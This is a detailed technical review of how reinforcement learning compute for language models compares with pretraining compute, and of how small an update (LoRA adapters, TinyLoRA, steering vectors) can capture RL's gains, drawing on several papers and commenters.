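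Longer episodes could do that if their length grew 100-fold, about the difference between a mathematics problem and one of the million-token agent tasks. But DeepSeek-R1's answers to AIME problems only about doubled in length between its first release and its May 2025 update, so scarce rewards are unlikely to explain all of the low slope on the AIME. Another possible cause is a shortage of good problems, which Epoch AI had named as a limit on further scaling.

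## The exchange rate disputed and re-estimated (late 2025 and 2026)

Ord's millionfold figure comes from an exponent of 3, meaning that RL compute has to grow as the cube of pretraining compute to produce the same gain. Critics soon questioned both the theory he had linked to that exponent and the charts he had read it from. In July 2026, researchers published an experiment that varied both kinds of compute in the same models and gave a separate estimate.

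### Why a constant shortage of bits cannot flatten the line

A commenter on Ord's post disputed the link he drew between RL's poor scaling and its low information per FLOP, arguing that getting less information by a constant factor would shift the scaling curve sideways without making it shallower.

Ord agreed that the theory had the wrong shape to explain the charts, and said he had meant only to suggest a connection between two large inefficiencies.

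The commenter also listed reasons why the shortage might widen during training. Rewards carry fewer bits as the model approaches a 100% success rate. Text also becomes more predictable during pretraining, though, so it is unclear which method this hurts more. A model can overfit to its RL tasks and then learn less and less about the benchmark from further rewards. Episodes also get longer as tasks get harder, which clearly counts against RL.

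Ord then estimated how much longer episodes could explain. DeepSeek's paper on R1 has a chart of the average length of R1-Zero's answers, which rose fairly steadily from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 training steps. (Ord called them episodes, but each step contained 512 episodes.) That is about one extra token per step. His argument runs as follows:

1. If answer length is proportional to the number of steps so far, step n costs an amount proportional to n.
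2. The first n steps together cost an amount proportional to 1 + 2 + … + n, which is roughly n²/2.
3. With 100 times the compute, the developer can therefore run only 10 times as many steps.
4. If the score rises by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in steps, it rises by half that amount for each tenfold increase in compute.

The commenter agreed and generalised the result. If episode length grows as nᵏ, total compute grows as nᵏ⁺¹, and the slope falls by a factor of k + 1. The table shows the exchange rate each exponent implies, and how fast episode length would have to grow to produce that exponent by itself.

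| Exponent | RL growth that matches 10× pretraining | RL growth that matches 100× pretraining | Episode length needed to explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10× | 100× | Constant |
| 1.5 | 32× | 1,000× | Grows as the square root of steps |
| 2 | 100× | 10,000× | Grows in proportion to steps |
| 3 | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | Grows as the square of steps |

R1-Zero's figures give an exponent below 2 because its answers started at 500 tokens rather than zero. With answers growing by one token per step, going from 800 steps to 8,000 multiplies the tokens by about 51, an exponent of 1.7. Going from 80 to 800 multiplies them by about 17, an exponent of 1.2. Longer episodes could therefore explain more than half of Ord's exponent, but not all of it. They could explain a larger share if his charts are combined with the Hex measurements, which lower the exponent from 3 to about 2.4.

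The argument assumes that the score depends on the number of steps and not on the extra tokens. But longer answers also raised R1-Zero's scores, so some of that compute was useful. Developers can also remove this part of the penalty by capping the length of answers, though the commenter noted that they have little reason to do so while good training problems are scarcer than compute.

The commenter expected the exponent to improve as the shortage of problems eased. RL began with very little compute, so for a while it was cheaper to add compute than to write new problems. As RL gets more expensive, developers will spend relatively more on problems, which should reduce overfitting and bring the slope closer to that of pretraining. The commenter guessed that the exponent would be between 1.5 and 2, and possibly closer to 1 if episode length stayed fixed. At 1.5, matching a 100-fold increase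 in pretraining would take 1,000 times as much RL compute, a thousandth of Ord's figure. The commenter based this guess on the economic argument and gave no measurements to support it.

### A better recipe can steepen the line

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) is the most detailed published reply to Ord. Epoch AI agreed with him that, when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer, extra inference is often a more efficient use of compute than extra RL. It was less convinced by his estimate that 10,000 times more RL compute is worth 100 times more inference. The estimate depends on a few data points from charts whose compute axes have no numbers, and the slopes of such charts often change with details that outsiders cannot see.

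Epoch AI also argued that OpenAI had little reason to use RL compute efficiently when it trained o1 and o3, because RL was still a small part of the total cost. Better algorithms and training tasks have probably steepened the line since then. As evidence, Epoch AI cited a study in which an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. It did not name the study, but the description matches a comparison in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

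Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how a model's success rate rises with RL compute. Most of their experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. They fitted each run with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)ᴮ)

Here R₀ is the success rate before RL, A is the ceiling that the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute that produces half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Going from 50% to 90% of the total gain takes 9 times the compute if B is 1 and 81 times if B is 0.5. Halving B therefore squares the multiple of compute needed, as halving the slope does for a straight line.

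Their improved recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing techniques, such as keeping the GPUs that generate answers running while others update the model, and dropping groups of attempts that all pass or all fail. ScaleRL approached a ceiling of 0.61, higher than those of the recipes behind several published models. Most of the techniques changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling, but a few raised the ceiling. For instance, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

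On a logarithmic compute axis, the curve is steepest at its midpoint, where its slope is about 0.58 × B × (A − R₀) per tenfold increase in compute. A doubled slope can therefore come from a larger B, a higher ceiling A, or both.

Doubling the slope of Ord's RL line would make it as steep as his inference line, so only his conversion from pretraining to inference would remain. The exponent would fall from 3 to 1.5, and matching 100 times more pretraining would take 1,000 times more RL compute instead of 1,000,000 times more. With the Hex conversion, it would take about 230 times more.

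This calculation shows how sensitive the estimate is, but it doesn't establish a new value. ScaleRL is steeper than GRPO, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o1's recipe was closer to GRPO or ScaleRL. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3. Pretraining methods also improve, and a steeper pretraining line would push the exponent back up.

The study supports one of Ord's assumptions, that RL performance follows a predictable curve. Khatri and colleagues fitted ScaleRL's curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted its performance up to 100,000. With a larger model, they predicted from 16,000 hours to 45,000. These predictions extrapolate by a factor of two to three, while Ord's claim covers a millionfold range.

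Unlike Ord's straight lines, the curve also has a ceiling. Gains take more and more RL compute as a model approaches the ceiling, and no amount of RL under the same recipe will push the model past it. A single exponent can describe only the middle of the curve.

Model size also matters. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers this study, reports that a larger model with about 17 billion parameters active at a time overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Ord's charts come from one or two base models, so a better base model could give a different slope.

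### Where longer thinking stops helping

Ord measured the gain from RL by how much extra inference would produce the same score. Another commenter on his post objected that this works only for scores that both RL and extra inference can reach. Longer thinking eventually stops helping any given model, and further training can raise the level at which that happens. The commenter asked whether the pretrained version of xAI's Grok 4 could match the finished model with 100 times more inference. If it could not, Ord's comparison leaves out something the finished model gained from RL.

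Ord replied that most of RL's benefit does come from letting models write longer answers, but repeated that developers pay for the longer answers every time the model is used. The two largely agreed about what RL does, but disagreed about how much it would cost and what users would pay.

Epoch AI also writes that RL lets models do tasks they could not do before with any amount of inference, such as many of METR's longer tasks. The ratio Ord used therefore has no finite value on those tasks.

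Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, provide some evidence about another way to use inference compute, letting a model try a problem many times. They measured how many problems a model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, before and after RL on mathematics problems. On BoxNet, a puzzle task the model had not trained on, RL raised the share solved on a single attempt from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34.0% to 51.0%. In mathematics, however, RL usually raised the score on one attempt but lowered it on 1,024.

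RL can therefore raise or lower the limit of what a model reaches with many attempts. Repeated attempts only partly test the objection, which concerned longer thinking. Counting a problem as solved when one attempt in 1,024 succeeds also assumes that someone can tell which attempt was right.

### How much pretraining a reasoning upgrade was worth

Before Ord published his estimate, Anson Ho and Arden Berg had already put a pretraining value on RL in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025. They asked how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match its reasoning version. Their method has four steps:

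1. Take a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit a curve relating their pretraining compute to their scores on a benchmark.
2. Pair a reasoning model with the ordinary model it probably came from, such as o1 with GPT-4o.
3. Use the curve to find how much pretraining compute would produce the reasoning model's score.
4. Divide this by the ordinary model's pretraining compute.

The estimate for o1 on GPQA Diamond was about 9. Estimates across several models and benchmarks ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10.

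This figure includes the effect of longer answers. To separate that from the effect of training, Ho and Berg compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which users can run with or without extended thinking. Training and longer thinking contributed about equally. Because the contributions multiply, a total gain equivalent to 10 times more pretraining means that each was worth about 3.2 times more (the square root of 10).

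Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10 to 20 times as many tokens. If this was worth 3.2 times more pretraining, inference compute has to grow as pretraining compute to the power of 2 to 2.6. Ord used an exponent of 1.5, so the higher figure would make his exchange rate worse. But the result depends heavily on the assumed total gain. If that gain was 100 times instead of 10, the exponent would be between 1 and 1.3.

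The gain of 3.2 times from training alone also took very little extra compute. Ho and Berg think these reasoning models used less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from. Matching the gain through pretraining would have taken 220% more compute, so each FLOP of RL was worth at least 11 FLOP of pretraining. This is compatible with a high exponent because Ho and Berg measured the total return on RL from its beginning, when it used little compute, while Ord's exponent describes how the return shrinks as RL compute grows.

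Ho and Berg consider their estimates highly uncertain. They had few models to fit their curves to, and had to guess which models belonged together. For example, they suggest that o3 may have come from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o. They also ignored improvements in pretraining methods between models, which probably led them to underestimate the value of reasoning.

The value also depends heavily on the benchmark. At its longest thinking setting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on competition mathematics as on GPQA Diamond. Ho and Berg found that reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks they checked, and little on tests of guessing where a photograph was taken and of writing fiction. They suspect that RL helps most where answers are easy to check, as they are in most benchmarks. An exchange rate estimated from mathematics probably overstates what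 RL can do for tasks that are hard to grade.

### Varying both kinds of compute in the same experiment

The estimates so far compare models whose developers changed several things at once. Shen, Li and colleagues (*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, 2026) instead trained their own models and varied pretraining and RL separately. They chose chess because a small model can learn to play it reasonably well and a program can check every move.

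They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games, using up to 52 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned the models on chess puzzles, with written lines of possible play as the reasoning. After that, they used RL on further puzzles, with a reward of 1 if the model found every correct move and 0 otherwise. Their main analysis covers 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, using four model sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

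They counted compute in FLOP, at 6 per parameter for each pretraining token and 10 per parameter for each token in an RL episode. The higher figure covers generating the answer, checking it against a reference copy of the model, and updating the weights. It does not account for how slow generation is, so RL would look worse if compute were measured in GPU-hours.

Over the range Shen and colleagues tested, the success rate rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of RL compute. A lower pretraining loss predicted a higher success rate at any given amount of RL compute, and models pretrained on more text also improved faster during RL. When they refitted their formula with each model size left out in turn, each tenfold increase in pretraining tokens added between 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points to the gain from a tenfold increase in RL compute. The RL slope therefore depends on the amount of pretraining,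 whereas a single exchange rate implies that it is fixed.

They then used the fitted formula to find how best to divide a fixed budget. The best share for RL rose from about 20% at the budget where the 50-million-parameter model was the best choice to about 28% at the budget where the 680-million-parameter model was.

Shen and colleagues do not turn these shares into an exchange rate, but the conversion is short. At the best split, moving one FLOP from pretraining to RL makes no difference to the score. Suppose each tenfold increase in pretraining compute P adds s_P to the score, and each tenfold increase in RL compute R adds s_R. One more FLOP then adds an amount proportional to s_P/P in pretraining and s_R/R in RL. Setting these equal gives

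s_P / s_R = P / R

The left-hand side is the exponent in the exchange rate. If RL's best share is 20%, P is four times R and the exponent is 4.

| Best share for RL | Exponent | RL growth that matches 100× pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Shen and colleagues, smaller budget) | 4 | 100,000,000× |
| 25% | 3 | 1,000,000× |
| 28% (Shen and colleagues, larger budget) | 2.6 | 140,000× |
| 33% | 2 | 10,000× |
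| 40% | 1.5 | 1,000× |

The chess results therefore give exponents both above and below Ord's 3, without using any of his data. They also suggest that an exponent of 3 is a reason to spend a quarter of the budget on RL. R1-Zero's RL took less than 4% of the GPU-hours that its pretraining did, so by this rule more RL would have helped it more than further pretraining.

The last column extends a local slope over a hundredfold increase in pretraining, which the experiment does not justify. Shen and colleagues describe their formula as a local approximation and do not expect the same numbers to hold at much larger scales. The exponent also fell as the budget grew, whereas Ord treats it as constant. Shen and colleagues attribute the rising RL share to diminishing returns from pretraining.

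The shares are uncertain because splits near the best one score almost as well. If the best share were 33% instead of 28%, the matching RL growth would fall from 140,000-fold to 10,000-fold. When Shen and colleagues left out the 680-million-parameter runs and predicted them from the smaller models, the typical error was 4.8 percentage points, much larger than for the other sizes.

The chess experiments also differ from language model training. Their pretraining loss fell much faster with additional tokens than it does for language models. The largest budget in the analysis was 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/300 of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. Answers to the puzzles could be at most 3,072 tokens long, while reasoning models often write 10,000 or more.

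Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model, which they pretrained mostly on mathematical text. They applied RL to checkpoints that had seen between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Again, a lower pretraining loss predicted a better score after RL, and more pretraining predicted faster improvement. This supports the same general pattern for text, but they worked out the best division of compute between pretraining and RL only for chess.

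The chess study also measured success within 16 attempts at each puzzle, which is relevant to the objection about limits. By this measure, RL barely improved the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse, and additional pretraining often helped more than the same compute spent on RL. The exchange rate is therefore more favorable to RL for first-attempt success than for success within 16 attempts.

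In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (November 2026), Patel, Confavreux and colleagues found a less regular pattern in how to divide compute, using a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. In this model, pretraining finds the useful features in unlabelled data, SFT provides a label for every decision in a sequence, though some labels are wrong, and RL gives a reward only if the whole sequence is right. With six decisions per sequence, a learner that gets each decision right half the time earns a reward once in 64 attempts on average. At 90% accuracy per decision, it earns one about half the time.

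In this model, the best share for RL can rise or fall as the total budget grows, so the steady rise in the chess experiments may hold only over the range that Shen and colleagues tested. Noisier SFT labels also increase the best share for RL in the model.

Patel and colleagues also find that pretraining sets a minimum error rate that neither SFT nor RL can get below. This minimum falls with the square root of the amount of pretraining data, so halving it takes four times as much data. Near the minimum, no increase in RL compute can match an increase in pretraining, so the exchange rate becomes infinite. The result depends on the assumption that SFT and RL cannot change the features learned in pretraining, whereas RL on a real language model can change any of its weights.

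## How little of a model's weights reinforcement learning needs to change (autumn 2025 to 2026)

RL may need to change only a few of a model's weights. If each episode supplies at most one bit, an RL run supplies far less information than a large model can store, so a small set of extra weights should be able to store everything the model learns from the run. Researchers have tested this by freezing a model and training only a small addition to it. In the most extreme experiments, training 13 numbers produced about two-thirds of the gain from RL on all 7.6 billion weights.

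### How LoRA keeps an update small

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. Full fine-tuning changes every entry. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves each matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

A has r rows and as many columns as W, while B has r columns and as many rows as W. The rank r determines the number of parameters in A and B, and α is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only A and B, which together form the adapter. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins.

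A rank-1 adapter can detect only one feature of each matrix's input, because A reduces that input to a single number. B then adds a fixed direction to the output in proportion to that number.

Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 8 billion weights, including matrices of 4,096 by 14,336 entries, or 58.7 million weights each. A rank-1 adapter for one of these matrices has 4,096 + 14,336 = 18,432 parameters. A rank-1 adapter for the whole model has about 2.7 million parameters, which Thinking Machines rounds to 3 million. The count is proportional to the rank, so it reaches 0.70 billion at rank 256.

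LoRA also cuts the compute for learning from each token by almost a third, because the software no longer calculates a gradient for every entry of W. It does not reduce the compute needed to generate the episodes.

### Rank 1 against full fine-tuning

In September 2025, John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512. At every rank they tried a range of learning rates (which set the size of each training step) and kept the best. LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning, so comparing the two at the same rate would have been misleading.

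For supervised training, they trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one pass over two datasets, one of instructions with good responses and one of worked reasoning. High-rank adapters kept pace with full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters followed the same learning curve at first, then learned more slowly after a point that depended on their rank.

In RL, the rank made no visible difference. Schulman and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and rewarded correct answers. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, as far as they could tell given the noise in RL. They repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B on a larger and harder set of problems, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens. Adapters of every size improved at almost the same pace as the full model, including on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, which were held out of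 training. In both cases the answers grew longer, and the models began to check their work and backtrack.

Schulman and colleagues had expected this from counting bits. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so its rewards held at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter has about 3 million parameters, and at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, it can store about 5.5 million bits, 17 times as many. The real margin is wider, because the rewards for 32 attempts at a question with one right answer hold at most about 5 bits in total, or 50,000 bits for the run.

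Supervised training fills the same adapter with far fewer examples. Schulman and colleagues estimate the loss on typical fine-tuning data at about 1 bit per token, so 5,500 answers of 1,000 tokens each contain enough bits to fill a rank-1 adapter. Reinforcement learning at one bit per episode would need 5.5 million episodes, slightly more than the whole R1-Zero run. The estimate for supervised training is an upper limit on what the model needs to store, since it can improve from a dataset without memorising every word.

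The RL results are consistent with this arithmetic but do not test it closely, because a rank-1 adapter would have had enough capacity to succeed even if each reward had supplied ten times as many bits. Schulman and colleagues also predicted that LoRA could reproduce R1-Zero's results, although R1-Zero has more than 80 times as many parameters as the models in their own RL experiments.

Others have repeated parts of the work. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret*, a public code repository, reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in both supervised training and RL when data was limited. Hugging Face shared a replication on its own SmolLM 3 model, where the rank-1 result "seems to partially hold", according to The Kaitchup's newsletter issue *Tiny Recursive Models for Very Specific Problems*.

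### Thirteen parameters

A sharper test has to shrink the update until RL stops working. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, did this with a method they call TinyLoRA. Ordinary LoRA cannot go below rank 1, which means millions of parameters, so they removed the rest in three stages:

1. They fixed the thin matrices in advance, using the directions in which W already has its strongest effect. Training then only has to learn how to recombine those directions, which takes a grid of r × r numbers per matrix.
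2. They built that grid as a weighted sum of fixed random grids. Training learns only the weights of the sum, and there can be as few as one.
3. They made several matrices share the same trained numbers. If all of them share, a single number controls the change to the whole model.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in the main experiments, has 28 layers with seven such matrices each, so one number per matrix makes 196 parameters. With 13 parameters, about 15 matrices share each number.

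Morris and colleagues trained this model on GSM8K with GRPO. It scored 91% with 13 trained parameters and 95% with 120. At 16 bits each, the 13 parameters take up 26 bytes.

The size of the gain is uncertain because Morris and colleagues give two scores for the 7-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning. Their discussion of this experiment gives 76%, which means that training 13 parameters added 15 points. Their table of harder tests lists 88.2% for that model and 76.0% for the 3-billion-parameter version. Starting from 88.2%, the gain would be about 3 points. Either the two experiments used different prompts or one figure belongs to the wrong model.

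The results on harder material do not depend on that question. Morris and colleagues trained on the hardest problems in MATH and averaged scores across six tests, from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME.

| Model | Untrained | 13 to 16 parameters | About 200 to 250 | About 100,000 to 130,000 | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7 | 37.1 | 45.0 | 46.9 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3 | 50.1 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 55.2 |
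| Qwen2.5-7B-Math | 37.2 | not reported | 43.7 | 55.0 | 59.5 |

For the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, training 13 parameters produced 66% of the gain from full training, and training 196 produced 87%. The smaller model needed about 500 parameters to reach a similar share. Morris and colleagues found the same pattern across the Qwen2.5 family, with larger models needing fewer trained parameters to come within 5% of their fully trained scores. They took the scores for the untrained and fully trained models from an earlier study, so small differences between columns may reflect different set-ups.

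Supervised training did much worse at this scale. On GSM8K it reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, and Morris and colleagues report that it needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL. They suggest that a written answer doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model uses capacity to learn the wording as well as the method. In RL the model writes many different answers to the same question, and averaging over them keeps only the features associated with success.

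That explanation is about the reward, but the source of the text matters too. In the supervised runs, the model trained on reference answers it had not written, so it also had to learn an unfamiliar style. A fairer comparison would use the model's own correct answers as the supervised examples.

Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, so the model retained at most 208 bits from that GSM8K run, given the original model and the fixed random grids. Morris and colleagues made three passes over 7,500 problems with four attempts at each, or 90,000 episodes, so the rewards could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. The model therefore retained at most one bit for every 430 episodes. The size of the update limits how many bits the model retained but does not show how many the rewards supplied.

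### How much mathematics the models already knew

A 26-byte update is too small to contain arithmetic, algebra and a style of reasoning. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and that training mainly changed how the model writes, for instance by making its answers longer. In their MATH runs, larger adapters tended to produce longer answers and higher rewards.

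Qwen models are a favourable case for low-rank RL. Schulman and colleagues chose Llama for their main RL comparison because Qwen's developers pretrain on data that improves its mathematics, which makes it hard to see what RL adds. Rank-1 LoRA also matched full fine-tuning on Llama, so pretraining like Qwen's cannot explain that result.

Exposure during pretraining may explain more about the very small updates. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models generally need about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance. With 100 trained parameters, a 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 60% on GSM8K, while a Qwen of the same size scored 74%. Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters but reached 85% with about 500, or one kilobyte. Differences in pretraining or architecture might therefore account for a tenfold difference in update size,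 but Llama's update is still about 5,000 times smaller than a rank-1 adapter.

The mathematics-specialised Qwen in the table should have seen more mathematics than the others, yet training 196 parameters gave it only 29% of the gain from full training, against 87% for the instruction-tuned model. It also started lower on GSM8K, at 65.5% against 88.2%. This may be because instruction tuning had already taught the other model to answer questions in an orderly way, which left less for RL to change.

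Llama's training text also includes plenty of mathematics, so none of these experiments shows what RL needs when a model starts with little relevant knowledge.

### How many weights full training changes

RL appears to leave most of a model's weights unchanged even when it can change all of them. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after training. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were the same after RL (86% for R1-Zero), compared with only 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning.

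They then tested whether training only the weights that change would be enough. They trained a model normally, noted which weights had changed, then went back to the starting model and trained it again with all the other weights frozen. With PRIME, an RL method that also scores the steps of an answer, the restricted model scored 72.2% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 69.8% for the normally trained one. More than 90% of the weights in the two models ended up the same.

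This subnetwork is small only compared with the whole model. A fifth of a 7-billion-parameter model is 1.4 billion weights, about 500 times as many as a rank-1 adapter has. Finding the subnetwork also requires a complete training run, so the experiment does not show how to reduce the compute that RL needs.

The number of changed weights is a poor measure of information. R1-Zero's training changed about 94 billion weights, or 14% of the total, which is nearly 18,000 for every bit of information its rewards could have contained.

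Mukherjee and colleagues attributed the pattern mainly to the text a model trains on. When they used supervised training on a model's own successful answers, about 91% of the weights stayed the same. When they trained on preferred and rejected answers unlike the model's own writing, a method they count as RL, only about 7% stayed the same. A model needs only small corrections when it trains on text to which it already assigns high probability, with or without a reward.

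Later work showed that rounding exaggerates how few weights RL changes. Models usually store and run their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values near a weight w are about |w|/128 apart. Rounding erases any change smaller than half that gap, or |w|/256, which is about 0.00004 for a weight of 0.01. RL commonly uses a learning rate of about 0.000003, which is also roughly how far each weight moves in one step, so a weight of 0.01 would need about 13 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed.

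Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured weight changes in five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient, but about 99% of the rounded weights did not change. The training software keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small changes add up until they are large enough to change the rounded value. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports that 0.4% to 0.5% of the rounded weights in Qwen3-1.7B change per step, and calculates that the rounded value of a typical drifting weight takes 50 to 200 steps to change.

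*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already counted the changed weights over whole training runs, using a test that allows for the size of each weight. Mukherjee and colleagues had used one fixed tolerance for all weights. With the size-adjusted test, RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while supervised training left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. The two RL runs that left the fewest weights unchanged, 38% and 36%, came from a project that trained a small model on a broad mixture of tasks. RL still changed fewer weights than supervised training, but the apparent sparsity largely disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate.

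Zhu and colleagues argue that the more meaningful pattern is which weights change. They compared five RL runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods. In one layer, the sets of weights changed by any two runs overlapped by about 58%, compared with about 43% expected by chance. The base model therefore partly determines which weights RL changes, so the list of changed weights holds less information about the task than its length suggests.

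Mukherjee and colleagues found that RL's changes to a typical matrix had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank. This need not conflict with the success of rank-1 adapters, because rank counts every direction in which a matrix changed, however slightly, and a little random noise is enough to raise it to the maximum. Full fine-tuning may change a matrix in every direction without needing all of those changes.

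### Adding one fixed vector to each layer

Steering vectors are simpler than LoRA. A language model passes a list of numbers for each token from one layer to the next, and a steering vector is a second list added to the first. The addition is the same for every token and every prompt, whereas the strength of a rank-1 adapter's effect can vary with the input. For Llama-3.1-8B, one vector after each of the 32 layers makes 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 parameters, about a twentieth as many as a rank-1 adapter has.

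In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained such vectors by RL with a pass-or-fail reward and froze the rest of the model. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K after training on that dataset.

| Model | Untrained | Steering vectors | LoRA, rank 4 | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 85.4% | 86.5% |
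| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 74.2% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 85.4% | 87.2% |

Steering vectors scored 5 to 7 points below full training on three of the four models. Rank-4 LoRA narrowed the gap on those three to one or two points, although Sinii and colleagues write that LoRA always closes it.

The untrained scores were probably near zero because the reward required the answer to appear inside a particular marker, which a base model without instruction tuning would seldom use. Arithmetic ability probably had little to do with it. Much of the rise may come from learning to use the marker, which a fixed change applied at every token could plausibly teach.

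On MATH, the vectors beat full training by 7 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The full run probably did not use its best settings, since a method that can change every weight should be able to do at least as well as one that cannot. Sinii and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only a narrow range of settings, which may make the small methods look better than they are.

A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), examined what the vectors do. The vector in the last layer mostly affects the first word of the answer, making openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. The vector one layer earlier favours words that describe a process and symbols that structure the text. These changes in style take little information to describe. The vectors also work on other models in the same family.

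In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models by RL on mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, then trained one vector per layer to make the original model imitate the RL-trained one. On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85% of the gain. Because the vectors were trained to copy a finished model, this measures how compactly the change can be described, but not whether a sparse reward could have found the same vectors. Sinii and colleagues' experiments address that question directly, as does *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026), in which vectors trained by RL alone on an image generator produced larger gains than two fully RL-tuned versions.

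Cai and colleagues also found that many different vectors work. On a set of science questions, they trained a series of vectors, requiring each to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. The first gave 67.5% accuracy and the eighth 62.0%. This may help explain why so few bits are enough, since it takes less information to find one of many workable changes than the only one.

### Do denser rewards need a larger adapter?

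If the size of the update depends on how much information the reward supplies, rewards with more bits per episode should need a higher LoRA rank. Mark Gernitis tested this in a 2026 Stanford course project, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* He trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with one algorithm and three kinds of reward: a single verdict on the answer, a score for each line of reasoning, and a larger model's score for each token. He ran each reward at five ranks and with full fine-tuning, three times each, for 54 runs. The untrained model scored 37.5%.

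| Reward | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 256 | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per answer | 55.0% | 52.7% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| One per line (best point in training) | 46.7% | 45.7% | 51.0% | 48.3% |
| One per token | 42.7% | 45.0% | 43.0% | 42.0% |

Rank made no consistent difference with any reward. Scoring each line of reasoning encouraged the model to write more lines. Its answers grew until they hit the length limit, it stopped giving a final answer, and accuracy fell to about zero at every rank.

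Gernitis concludes that reward bits and adapter size are not linked, and that training dynamics matter more. His experiment is too small to settle this. Each run had 100 steps, with 16 attempts per step and at most 1,536 tokens per answer, for a maximum of 2.5 million tokens. A rank-1 adapter for this model has about 1.1 million parameters, which can store about 2.2 million bits at 2 bits each. Even if the densest reward had supplied a full bit per token, it would barely have filled this adapter, and the real figure was probably far lower. Rank 1 should therefore have been enough whether or not the hypothesis is true.

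The measurements are also imprecise. Gernitis tested on 100 problems, which he says gives an uncertainty of about 5 points. Rank 4 with one verdict per answer scored 46.7%, well below both rank 1 and full fine-tuning. That is more likely noise than a sign that RL needs more capacity, since the ranks on either side did better. A stronger test would use adapters as small as Morris and colleagues' or a run long enough to use a rank-1 adapter's full capacity.

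### Where small updates fall short

In some results, a very small update does not capture all of the gain from RL. In the experiments of Morris and colleagues, the mathematics-specialised Qwen scored 40% on the 2024 AIME after full training and 30% with about 100,000 trained parameters. That difference is 3 of the exam's 30 problems, so it could be chance, but the adapter version also averaged 4.5 points lower across all six tests. Even that adapter has far fewer parameters than ordinary rank-1 LoRA, so the shortfall does not contradict the results of Schulman and colleagues.

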